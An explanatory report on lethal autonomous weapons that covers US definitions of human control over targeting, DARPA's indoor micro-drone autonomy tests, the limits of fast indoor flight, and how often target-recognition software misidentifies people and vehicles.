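# Lethal autonomous weapons, micro-drone swarms and human control over firing decisions

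## What makes a weapon autonomous, and where the human stands

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without any further decision by its operator. Campaigners often call such weapons "killer robots", but the category is based on function, not shape. It can include a gun on a warship or a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar, and it could include a group of small drones told to search a building for people. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. They still have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

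An uncrewed armed drone is remotely operated, not autonomous, if a pilot steers it by radio and decides when to strike. A weapon can be autonomous with only a sensor and a preset description of what to hit. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews pointed out in its account of the CCW talks.

### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: finding a target, identifying it, tracking it, striking it and checking the result. Suppose a unit sends a small armed drone towards a road where it expects enemy armoured vehicles. Before launch, a commander chooses the weapon, the area and the purpose of the flight. What happens next depends on whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop.

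| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator or software picks out vehicles in the camera image | Software picks them out while an operator watches | Software picks them out |
| Identify and select | Operator chooses one vehicle, or approves one that software proposes | Software chooses; operator can object | Software chooses |
| Track | Operator or software keeps the vehicle in view | Software keeps it in view; operator can still object | Software keeps it in view |
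| Attack | Drone strikes the vehicle that the operator chose | Drone strikes unless the operator stops it | Drone strikes |
| Check | Operator reviews the result | Operator reviews the result | People learn the result afterwards, if at all |

Target selection is the most important step. A drone with an operator in the loop attacks only if the operator acts. When the operator is on the loop, they must step in to prevent an attack, so the drone may strike if they are slow, distracted or cut off by jamming.

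Even with nobody in the loop, someone has chosen to launch the weapon, and has chosen where and against what kind of target. But according to Anews, the person operating the weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

A person can be in the loop without watching the weapon until impact. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons, described an example to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Some Ukrainian drones can carry on to a target after jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre. Engineers call the software that steers this final stretch terminal guidance. If the pilot had already picked the target, a person was in the loop at the step that counts, but the pilot can no longer call off the strike if a child walks into view.

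People also use the loop labels loosely. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an unpublished targeting doctrine, revised by the Pentagon in April 2026, uses "human in the loop" to describe systems "in which a human initiates actions". That is a weaker test than requiring a human to approve a target, because someone who launches a weapon that will choose its own targets has also initiated an action.

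### The US categories

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09, defines the term more exactly. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where engaging a target means using force against it. This class includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which let operators step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

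The 2012 edition of the directive had "human operator" in the first of these definitions. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition drops the word "human" but defines an operator as "a person", so the change seems to matter little.

The Congressional Research Service pairs semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop", supervised ones with "on the loop" and autonomous ones with "out of the loop". The pairing is useful but imprecise, because the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. A government can therefore truthfully say both that it has autonomous weapons and that a person supervises each one.

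The pairing also fits fire-and-forget missiles poorly, although they count as semi-autonomous. In Horowitz's example, a pilot believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and launches a missile at it. After a certain distance, the missile's guidance sensor, called the seeker, switches on and detects a radar, and the missile homes in on it. Nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch, and the radar it detects might be on the roof of a school. The Department of Defense accepts this as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will pick up only the target that the operator selected before launch.

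All these definitions classify a weapon by who selects the target, not by how sophisticated its software is. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time its own shot and guide itself to impact, as long as the operator controls selection. A drone with excellent image recognition can therefore be semi-autonomous, while a 1980s gun that selects its own targets using simple fixed rules is autonomous.

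Defining autonomy by who picked the target is sensible because a test based on technology would need rewriting with each generation of software. An investigator would also ask who picked the target after a wrongful strike. Horowitz told Schneider that US policy and law essentially require human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. A definition based on the operator's choice at least helps identify the person responsible.

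Whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on what counts as selecting a target. The Department of Defense allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft. Choosing a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as selecting. Horowitz described a weapon that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and runs each image through a classifier (software that sorts pictures into categories) until one matches a Russian tank, which it then destroys. The weapon is autonomous under the directive because a person chose the area and the type of target but not the particular tank.

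Some drones are harder to classify because they can fit more than one category. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius, which can carry out the entire mission cycle by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on whether to attack, which puts a person in the loop. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends partly on the choice to let a system act alone. That seems right, and it means that nobody looking at such a drone from outside can tell which way its owner runs it. A change of procedure or settings may be enough to turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

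These definitions may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update the directive, and no revised text appears to be public. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should cover the software that commands drones and missiles as well as the weapons themselves. Such software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike, while a drone that only flies where a central program sends it does not select the target. The argument follows from the directive's own logic, because if selection is the test, it should apply wherever selection happens. The limits of the proposal are less clear, since it would include any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could cover planning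 tools that only make recommendations to an officer. Just Security prefers to keep the present categories and tighten them, though it also acknowledges pressure on rules that consider only the individual weapon.

### Old weapons and a different kind of target

According to Horowitz, around 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a large rapid-fire gun on warships. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response. The Phalanx fits the supervised category because a crew is on hand to switch it off.

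The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Its targets are enemy radars that are transmitting. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the US definition. It homes in on the same kind of signal as the pilot's radar-seeking missile, but its operator launches it to attack whichever radars it finds instead of one chosen beforehand.

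These weapons have drawn less alarm than the idea of a drone that hunts people, in large part because of their targets. A missile flying at a ship is dangerous whoever built it, and it has no civilian version. A radar emits a signal that a sensor can compare with a stored list. Deciding whether to attack such targets is largely a matter of recognising the object, though the surroundings also matter, as the radar on the school roof shows.

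Recognising that a target is a person gives an attacker little basis for deciding whether the attack is lawful. In a town, a fighter and a shopkeeper may wear the same clothes, and someone carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep. A soldier who surrenders or lies wounded is no longer a lawful target, although he looks much as he did a minute before. The attacker needs to know a person's role and conduct, which a camera records only in part. US policy treats human targets differently from equipment. Supervised weapons for local defence are exempt from the Pentagon's special senior review only if they target equipment.

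The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Three of its rules bear directly on the decision to fire. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking the target again, waiting for a street to empty or calling off the attack.

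An operator who selects a target on a live picture can apply all of these rules to the scene at hand, but a commander who launches a weapon with nobody in the loop has to apply them in advance, without knowing exactly where or when it will attack. At sea or over an empty stretch of desert, the commander may be able to make a reasonable forecast. In a town, the number of bystanders can change within seconds, and this changes whether a strike is proportionate. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that these weapons make the law harder to obey because their effects are difficult to predict and limit.

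US officials, by contrast, argued in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service that automated identification and targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Horowitz similarly points out that guided weapons are far more precise than the area bombing of the Second World War. The comparison is fair but limited, because most of the historical gain came from weapons whose targets people had picked, and hitting a chosen point accurately is different from choosing the right one.

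### Swarms, masses and micro drones

Drones that each need their own pilot are a mass rather than a swarm, however many are in the air. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, and each drone in a typical strike still has its own pilot. Getting one first-person-view drone (which the pilot flies using the image from its camera) onto a target takes three to six people, including an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. At that rate, a hundred simultaneous strikes would require 300 to 600 people, unless the crews shared some of the work. The supply of trained people therefore limits the size of the mass.

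The drones in a swarm share information and divide tasks among themselves. If one searches a street, the others do not need to search it again, and if one crashes, another can take over its task. This coordination allows a single operator to direct many aircraft, which is the main appeal of swarms to militaries.

A swarm need not be autonomous in the US sense, because its drones may plan their own routes and search areas while a person approves every target. A single drone can also be fully autonomous. But swarms tend to become more autonomous in practice, because one operator facing dozens of proposed targets has little time to assess each.

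Swarms also complicate the idea of a specific target group. In a Just Security scenario, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful whether the commander's selection still covers them. It is also unclear how far the commander is responsible if one of those strikes breaks the law.

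A drone's size is separate from its autonomy. A micro drone is an uncrewed aircraft small enough to fly through a door or window, from palm-sized craft to quadcopters (drones with four rotors) weighing a few kilograms. Authorities that classify drones by weight use different limits, and for attacks inside buildings, doorway width is a more useful measure. A micro drone may well have a pilot who makes every decision, but walls weaken the radio link, so the case for letting the aircraft operate by itself is stronger indoors.

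## How small drones learned to fly indoors without a pilot

Walls weaken the radio link between a small drone and its pilot, and they often block GPS, the satellite signals from which the drone works out its position. In December 2014 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the Pentagon, announced Fast Lightweight Autonomy, a programme to enable small drones to fly without either. According to DARPA's *Zoom in, Zoom out* (2014), the agency wanted drones small enough to pass through an open window and able to fly at up to 20 metres a second (45 miles an hour) through rooms, stairways and corridors.

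Flying without GPS is difficult because small drones use it for more than navigation. JC Ledé, who later managed the programme, explained in DARPA's *Smart Quadcopters Find their Way without Human Help or GPS* (2017) that they also use it to correct errors in their estimated height and speed. Without those corrections, the software soon cannot distinguish level flight from a steep turn.

DARPA gave three research teams the same commercial quadcopter, and each team added its own sensors and wrote its own software. One team came from the University of Pennsylvania, one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the engineering laboratory Draper, and one from the company Scientific Systems. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) gives the fullest account of the tests. It describes the intended mission as a ten-minute flight with a range of up to a kilometre, with all computing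 done on board using 20 watts.

### Test flights from 2016 to 2018

DARPA's *FLA Program Takes Flight* (2016) reports the first results, from tests in a hangar on Cape Cod. Quadcopters carrying their sensors reached 20 metres a second, but they avoided obstacles by themselves only when flying slowly.

Four larger experiments followed. Before each run, the team loaded the direction and distance to a goal, along with pictures of the red barrel or vehicle that marked it. The drone then had to get there around whatever stood in the way and, from the second experiment onwards, fly back. Norton and Yanco report these results for the three teams combined:

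| Date | Course | Reached the goal | Also returned | Highest speed given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Mock warehouse, indoors | 71 of 120 runs (59%) | Not required | 8.5 m/s (average over a run) |
| November 2016 | Open ground and trees, with a building or container to avoid | 39 of 136 (29%) | 19 (14%) | 5.5 m/s (average) |
| January 2017 | More complex terrain, with structures to fly through | 91 of 253 (36%) | 38 (15%) | 20 m/s |
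| May 2017 | Outdoors, into a building and back out | 49 of 303 (16%) | 23 (8%) | 7.5 m/s (average) |

The courses became harder, so the falling success rates do not mean the software got worse. But the drones met the speed target on an outdoor course, and these results do not show them flying at 20 metres a second through rooms and corridors.

The test for success was also lenient by indoor standards, since a run succeeded if the drone came within about 12 metres of the barrel or vehicle. That margin is reasonable in a wood, but in a block of flats a circle 24 metres across could include several homes. The success rates are therefore weak evidence that a drone could find a particular room.

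Some failures were harmless. Sometimes a quadcopter stopped partway along the course, hovered, and flew back to the start, as it was programmed to do when it could not determine its next move. Another got close to the barrel, took a wrong turn into a different clearing and kept going until a safety pilot took over by radio. Others hit trees or the side of the hangar. In a few of those crashes, according to DARPA, the drone was flying too fast for the safety pilot to react. These pilots were fully on the loop, watching a single aircraft with a working override, but they could not always intervene in time.

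In 2018 the teams moved to a mock town in Georgia for the second phase. The Pennsylvania team had halved the size of its drone and cut its weight by more than half. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) describes how the drone took off outside and flew through a second-storey window with inches to spare. It then flew down a hallway looking for open rooms, found a stairwell, descended to the ground floor and left through an open door. The MIT and Draper team removed sensors to save weight and tried to do as much as possible with one camera. Its software also recognised cars and buildings and marked them on a map.

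The window flight came closest to the programme's original aim, and it shows that a small drone could enter and search a building by itself. DARPA does not say in its announcement how many attempts it took. By then each team was flying a different kind of mission, so Norton and Yanco leave the second phase out of their comparison.

### From camera image to motor command

Many times a second, a drone flying by itself senses its surroundings, estimates its position, updates a map, chooses a path and adjusts its motors. *Fast, Autonomous Flight in GPS-Denied and Cluttered Environments* (Mohta, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Pennsylvania team's drone did this in the first warehouse experiment.

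Two forward-facing cameras took 40 pictures a second. Software picked out distinctive points in each picture, such as the corner of a box, and measured how far they had shifted since the previous picture. Nearby points shift more than distant ones as a drone moves, so the software could work out the drone's movement from the pattern of shifts, a method called visual odometry. A motion sensor measured acceleration and rotation, and a laser pointing downwards measured height. A statistical filter predicted the drone's position from the motion sensor's readings and corrected the prediction whenever a new camera or height reading arrived.

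Cameras need enough light and contrast to find those points. *Experiments in Fast, Autonomous, GPS-Denied Quadrotor Flight* (Mohta, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of the drone flying from a dim interior into bright sunlight. Its software had to cut the exposure time from 10 milliseconds to 0.01 milliseconds. In the dark, a longer exposure lets in more light but blurs the picture if the drone is moving. Smoke hides surfaces and scatters light, which causes problems for both cameras and laser scanners.

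Plain surfaces cause navigation errors even in good light. The warehouse's smooth floor had almost nothing to track, so the software relied on points far down the aisle. The two cameras were only 20 centimetres apart, too close to measure long distances well. The software sometimes miscalculated how far the drone had travelled, and some runs missed the goal as a result.

Each position estimate builds on the one before, so small errors add up, which engineers call drift. In a laboratory flight of more than 60 metres, the final estimate was less than 0.6 metres out, an error of about 1 per cent. Errors in heading can matter more. On a 65-metre warehouse course, the drone had to slide sideways from one aisle into another, and its cameras lost every point they were tracking, so its estimated heading drifted. Over that distance, an error of one degree puts a drone more than a metre off course,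 which could be enough to make it miss a doorway and hit the wall.

The drone mapped its surroundings with a laser scanner that nodded up and down, while software marked which small cubes of space contained something solid. This detailed map covered only about 15 metres by 10 around the drone. Keeping it small saved computing power and limited the effect of drift, which had little time to build up while the drone was making the map. A second, much coarser map recorded walls and explored areas so that the drone would not keep flying into the same dead end. The team warned that the scanner's view was too sparse to detect small obstacles reliably.

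Next, a route-finding algorithm searched the map for a way towards the goal. Other software turned the route into a smooth curve that the drone could fly. The team's early planner assumed that the drone was starting from rest, so when an obstacle appeared in front of a fast-moving drone, the planner sometimes found no path. The drone then made a blind emergency stop, occasionally hitting something nearby. By 2018 Mohta and colleagues had replaced this planner with one that took the drone's current speed into account.

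The last step compared the drone's estimated position with the planned one 200 times a second and calculated how far to tilt and how much thrust to apply. A faster loop turned these values into motor speeds. At 15 metres a second, air resistance left the drone about 3 metres from its planned position, until the team added a correction that brought the error below a metre.

None of these steps needs a radio link. In some warehouse runs, Mohta and colleagues lost contact with the drone behind the scaffolding, and it still completed the task. That ability is useful in a drone searching for earthquake survivors, but losing contact with an armed drone creates the same problem as jamming, because the operator can no longer control it.

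### Why indoor flight is slow

To avoid hitting an obstacle in its path, a drone must stop or turn within the distance its sensors can cover. The distance needed to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the drone's speed, t is the delay between the obstacle coming into view and the start of braking, and a is how sharply the drone slows down. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the distance covered while braking.

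Suppose a drone takes 0.1 seconds to start braking and then slows at 10 metres per second squared, roughly the acceleration of a falling object. At 20 metres a second, it travels 2 metres before braking and 20 metres while braking, or 22 metres in all. At 5 metres a second, it travels 0.5 metres before braking and 1.25 metres while braking, or 1.75 metres in all. Reducing the speed to a quarter therefore makes the stopping distance more than twelve times shorter.

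The Pennsylvania team designed its drone around this constraint. Typical sensors could detect obstacles 20 to 25 metres away, so a drone flying at 20 metres a second had to brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. Even at that rate, it needed 20 metres to stop. The team's 2018 planner produced a new path three times a second, so the drone could take a third of a second to respond to an obstacle that appeared just after an update. It would travel almost 7 metres in that time, which raised its stopping distance to almost 27 metres, beyond the range of the sensors.

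Sight lines indoors are usually much shorter. If a drone turns a corner and finds a wall 4 metres ahead, it can stop in time only if it is flying at 8 metres a second or less, given the 0.1-second delay. Faster perception would help only a little. At 20 metres a second, removing the delay would cut the stopping distance from 22 metres to 20, because the drone needs the remaining 20 metres to brake. A drone can sometimes swerve instead of stopping, but a corridor leaves little room for that.

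Software that allows for unseen obstacles slows a drone further. The Pennsylvania planner treated anything beyond its map as a possible obstacle, so every path had to end with the drone stopped inside the mapped area. The drone flew itself at up to 7 metres a second in an empty warehouse aisle, while a human pilot had flown it at more than 15 metres a second in a 50-metre aisle.

Later planners tried to recover some of that speed. *FASTER* (2019), an MIT project that DARPA's programme helped fund, plotted a quick route through space the drone had not yet seen but always kept a safe route through space known to be clear. Its drone reached 3.6 metres a second in real flights. *FLAP* (2026) describes two difficulties that remain. A drone tilts when it flies fast, which can point its sensor below the direction of travel, and a drone whose planner assumes unseen space is empty may have to brake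 suddenly when a hidden obstacle appears.

### Races against human pilots

Racing drones have flown much faster. In 2023 the University of Zurich's Swift system, described in *Nature*, became the first autonomous drone to beat human racing champions. The researchers set up the track and conditions themselves in a flight laboratory.

In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology won at a competition in Abu Dhabi where the organisers supplied the drones and designed the track. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, the team's own account, says that its drone beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout tournament and reached 95.8 kilometres an hour, or about 27 metres a second. *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise*, from the organiser Technology Innovation Institute,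 says only that the drone outpaced "a world-leading human pilot", which may refer just to the final. In a separate event against other autonomous drones, it completed two laps of a 170-metre course in 17 seconds, according to Bernama's *MAVLab Wins Big at Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone Championship, Beats Human Pilot* (2025). Its average speed was therefore 20 metres a second, which DARPA had asked for in 2014.

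The Delft drone had a single forward-facing camera, which gave it a view much like a human racing pilot's. Its main novelty was a neural network, trained by trial and error, that commanded the motors directly. Most autonomous drones calculate a desired movement and pass it to a conventional controller, which works out the motor speeds. Direct control let the Delft drone fly closer to its physical limits. The approach grew out of work at the European Space Agency, where researchers found that neural networks could imitate the results of demanding control calculations in a small fraction of the time.

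A race tests only some of the skills a drone needs inside an unfamiliar building. The course is fixed and marked by gates, and the drone flies it more than once. The drone must estimate its position and control its motors extremely well, but it does not have to find a route, search rooms, deal with closed doors or fly slowly enough to stop for an obstacle around the next corner. The Abu Dhabi race is strong evidence that onboard software can fly a drone indoors at 20 metres a second, but much weaker evidence that it could do so in a house it has never entered.

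Commercial drones can do parts of DARPA's original mission. Norton and Yanco cite Skydio's drones, which avoid obstacles using similar techniques and fly at up to 20 metres a second, and Shield AI's Nova 2, which explores and maps unknown buildings by itself. They add that commercial drones had not yet achieved the full task, which was to reach a distant goal without GPS, using only a compass direction and a satellite image. Drones can also be much smaller than DARPA's quadcopters, which weighed about five pounds. *Aerial Field Robotics* (2024) lists a 72-gram drone from the Delft laboratory that could detect racing gates with a small onboard camera.

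### What DARPA wanted the drones for

Before any of the test flights, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a 2015 comment in *Nature* that the programme pointed towards lethal robots. That year he also addressed the CCW meeting in Geneva as an AI expert. According to eeNews Europe's *ai expert say no to autonomous killer robots*, he said two DARPA programmes foreshadowed the planned use of autonomous weapons: Fast Lightweight Autonomy and CODE, which was about drones working in teams. He also argued that technology from self-driving cars, combined with the kind of tactical control that DeepMind's software had learned, could support "urban search-and-destroy missions". World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) also treats the two programmes as clues to how armies might use autonomous weapons in cities.

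DARPA's programme page, *Fast Lightweight Autonomy*, lists uses such as checking a building for threats before soldiers enter, looking for a downed pilot under a forest canopy and finding survivors after an earthquake. None of DARPA's public announcements between 2014 and 2018 mentions arming the drones, but they show that the research was for soldiers as well as rescuers. In 2018 DARPA said that a drone that needs no radio link makes it harder for an enemy to detect nearby troops, and that the Army Research Laboratory would develop the software further for "potential military applications".

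Russell was right that the capability carries over to weapons. A drone that is given a photograph of an object, a direction and a distance, and can then find its own way there without a radio link, has much of what an autonomous weapon would need to reach a target in a building. His claim about planned use is a claim about what DARPA intended, and the public record contains no plan to arm these drones. That absence is only weak evidence against him, since a research office need not announce, or even know, how an army will later use its software.

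Russell also considered the technology ready in 2015, but the test results suggest he was premature, at least for small drones entering buildings. Two years later, in the most realistic of DARPA's experiments, the drones reached the goal in fewer than one run in six. The target was also unusually easy to recognise. The Pennsylvania team's software found the barrel by its bright red colour, yellow stripes and cylindrical shape.

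## How a weapon picks a target, and how often it is wrong

The Pennsylvania team knew the colour and shape of its barrel before the drone took off. Finding soldiers or armoured vehicles is harder, because the weapon must recognise people and machines that its designers have never photographed, whatever the light and weather. It uses a classifier that has learned from thousands of labelled pictures what each category tends to look like.

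### From camera image to target

In the detection step, software searches each image for regions that might contain an object and draws a box around each one. In the classification step, it compares the contents of each box with categories it has learned, such as "person" or "vehicle", and gives the match a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many modern detectors do both steps in one pass. A score of 0.9 does not guarantee that nine in ten boxes with that score are classified correctly. Someone has to check the accuracy on images with known answers, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the test.

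Someone also sets a threshold before the flight, and the software reports only the boxes that score above it. In an example from *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing military drones in simulation, a vehicle counts as detected at a score above 0.35. A single image is weak evidence, so a tracker links the boxes from successive images into one moving object. The simulated drone in *REBAR* acted on a target only after it had seen it several times from different viewpoints and given it the same label in consecutive images.

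Terminal guidance relies mostly on tracking. A person has already picked the target, and the software has to find the same object in each new image. It may lose a tank behind smoke or switch to a similar one beside it, but it does not have to classify the object as a tank. A weapon that searches for anything matching a category has to classify every object it detects, and it can make a mistake each time. Hit rates claimed for drones in Ukraine are therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether the drones were tracking a chosen target or searching for one.

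### Why most flagged people can be the wrong ones

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are lawful targets. Its classifier finds 95 per cent of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 95 lawful targets and 198 other people (2 per cent of 9,900). Only about 32 per cent of the 293 people it flags are lawful targets.

The classifier is right about 9,797 of the 10,000 people, or 98 per cent. Its maker could truthfully advertise that accuracy, but software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99 per cent of them.

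Most of the flags are wrong because the base rate, the share of lawful targets among the people in view, is low. When other people outnumber targets 99 to 1, even a small error rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. If 5,000 of the 10,000 were lawful targets, as might happen along a front line that most civilians have left, the same classifier would flag 4,750 lawful targets and 100 other people, and 98 per cent of its flags would be right. An error rate measured at the front is therefore a poor guide to how many of a weapon's targets would be wrong in a town.

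Raising the threshold cuts the number of wrong flags but misses more targets. In this table the second row is the example above, and the other rows use invented figures to show the pattern:

| Threshold | Lawful targets flagged | Lawful targets missed | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 495 (5%) | 17% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 198 (2%) | 32% |
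| High | 80 | 20 | 50 (0.5%) | 62% |
| Very high | 60 | 40 | 10 (0.1%) | 86% |

Even at the highest threshold, one flag in seven is wrong, and the weapon misses 40 of the 100 targets. A commander whose troops are under fire from those 40 has a strong reason to lower the threshold again. To find 95 targets with only 5 wrong flags, the software could flag only about one in 2,000 of the other people. That would take a better classifier, because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

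If the software had to flag a person in two images, and its errors in each were independent, it would flag about 90 lawful targets and only 4 other people. But errors in successive images are rarely independent. A farmer whose spade resembles a rifle in one image will probably look much the same in the next.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, used real pictures to measure the effect of the threshold. They trained YOLO11n, a widely used small detector, on HERIDAL, a set of aerial images from mountain rescue exercises. They tested it on pictures from 15 locations, each time using a version trained without pictures from that location. A looser threshold raised the share of people found from 45 to 53 per cent, but false alarms rose from 0.87 to 1.68 per image. The images contained two people on average, and even at the stricter setting about half of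 the model's detections were not people. That share would be higher for a drone searching mostly empty ground.

Venkat and Anjali chose the detector's threshold at one location to allow 0.5 false alarms per image, but at new locations the detector produced 1.7 times as many. In an earlier run, it produced more than three times as many false alarms as intended. An army that tunes a weapon on its own training ground cannot assume that the error rate it measured there will hold elsewhere.

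### New ground, weather and angles

A classifier learns whatever separates the categories in its training pictures, which may not be the object itself. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, showed this with radar images, which work through cloud and darkness. His software correctly identified 99.1 per cent of the images in MSTAR, a set covering ten types of military vehicle and in use since the 1990s. When he blanked out the vehicles in both the training and the test images, leaving only a thin border of ground, it still got 73.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The software could evidently often identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

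That shortcut fails when the ground changes. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), from China's National University of Defense Technology, presents a larger image set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained his software on the two simplest scenes, and it scored 96.8 per cent on held-back images from them. In factory, urban and woodland scenes it scored 22.8 per cent. Hiding the background raised that score to 30.8 per cent, so the surroundings had been misleading the software, but most of the drop remained. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better.

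Accuracy also depended heavily on the viewing angle. When Shaya tested the software at an angle 15 degrees steeper or shallower than the nearest one in its training images, it identified 57 per cent of vehicles on average, and at 45 degrees only 26 per cent. For vehicle types with no training images from the test angle, accuracy fell from 22.4 to 9.0 per cent when most other types had such images. The software usually mistook these vehicles for types that did have images from that angle. An army is likely to have many pictures of enemy tanks and few of local lorries, so if the same effect applies, the software will mistake some lorries for tanks.

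Tests on people seen from the air show similar losses. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, added simulated smoke, dust, rain and darkness to HERIDAL and to SARD, a set of staged rescue scenes filmed from lower altitude. They tested three detectors of different designs and kept each threshold fixed, as it would be in flight. These are the shares of people found at the most severe level of each condition, from the worst detector to the best:

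| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Glare from water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0.3–6% | 78–86% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The low-light images kept about 4.5 per cent of their original light, roughly equivalent to a dim dusk. The two rain figures probably differ because the simulated streaks grow with the size of the image, and HERIDAL's images are much larger. Glare also raised one detector's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655. A false alarm during a rescue wastes an operator's time, but each one could lead to an attack if a weapon can fire without human approval.

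Both authors list a high school as their affiliation, and most of their test conditions are artificial, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the results. They also tested one detector on 300 real night images, and it found 2 of 759 people. After extra training on darkened images, it found 4. Some of this failure may come from the urban setting of the night images rather than the darkness.

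Thermal cameras show warm bodies at night, but they also have faults. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of software that detects drones rather than people, describes targets that the software missed after the camera automatically changed its contrast.

Detection also depends on movement and clothing. Venkat and Anjali filmed volunteers from heights of up to 117 metres. At 117 metres, a person walking along a trail was among the YOLO11n detector's 16 strongest candidates in up to 92 per cent of images. A person in earth-coloured clothes who kept still was among them in at most 7.5 per cent, though this comes from a few clips at one site. They also describe a real search in which other researchers ran a detector over 18,759 images. The detector had found 84 per cent of people in the HERIDAL dataset, but in the search it produced no useful lead, missed members of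 the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

Few military results are public. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested detectors trained on civilian pictures against unpublished military footage from France and Norway. The team came from European research institutes and arms companies such as Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 on average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms across all confidence thresholds. For small objects seen from the air, no detector scored above 10 on a stricter version that also requires the boxes it draws around objects to fit tightly. Some low scores reflect trivial faults, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel.

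This test used civilian software, not fielded weapons, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. More training can help. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) improved detection in unfamiliar regions by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original region alone. But their method requires pictures of the new region, which an army may not have when a war starts.

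Distance matters at least as much. In Liezenga and colleagues' tests, every detector without extra training scored at least 58 on the stricter measure for people who appeared large in the image. People would appear at least that large to a micro drone's camera inside a room, so the drone could probably detect them, but detecting a person does not establish that they are a lawful target.

### Decoys and conduct

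Enemies deliberately try to fool the software that identifies targets. A decoy tank works because the software judges by appearance, and a good decoy looks like a tank. Testers can include the decoys they know about, but the enemy can adapt after seeing the weapon in use, so the weapon may succeed less often during a war than it did in tests beforehand.

Judging conduct is harder still, because a soldier who drops a rifle may be surrendering or about to pick up a heavier weapon, and a length of pipe on a civilian's shoulder can look like a launcher. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons cannot understand the subtle clues to people's intentions. This is a campaign group's judgement, not a measurement, but the published tests give little reason to dismiss it. HERIDAL, SARD and the European military footage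 label people only as people. Liezenga and colleagues even put buses and tanks into a single "vehicle" category, and note that an operator would have to assess the threat.

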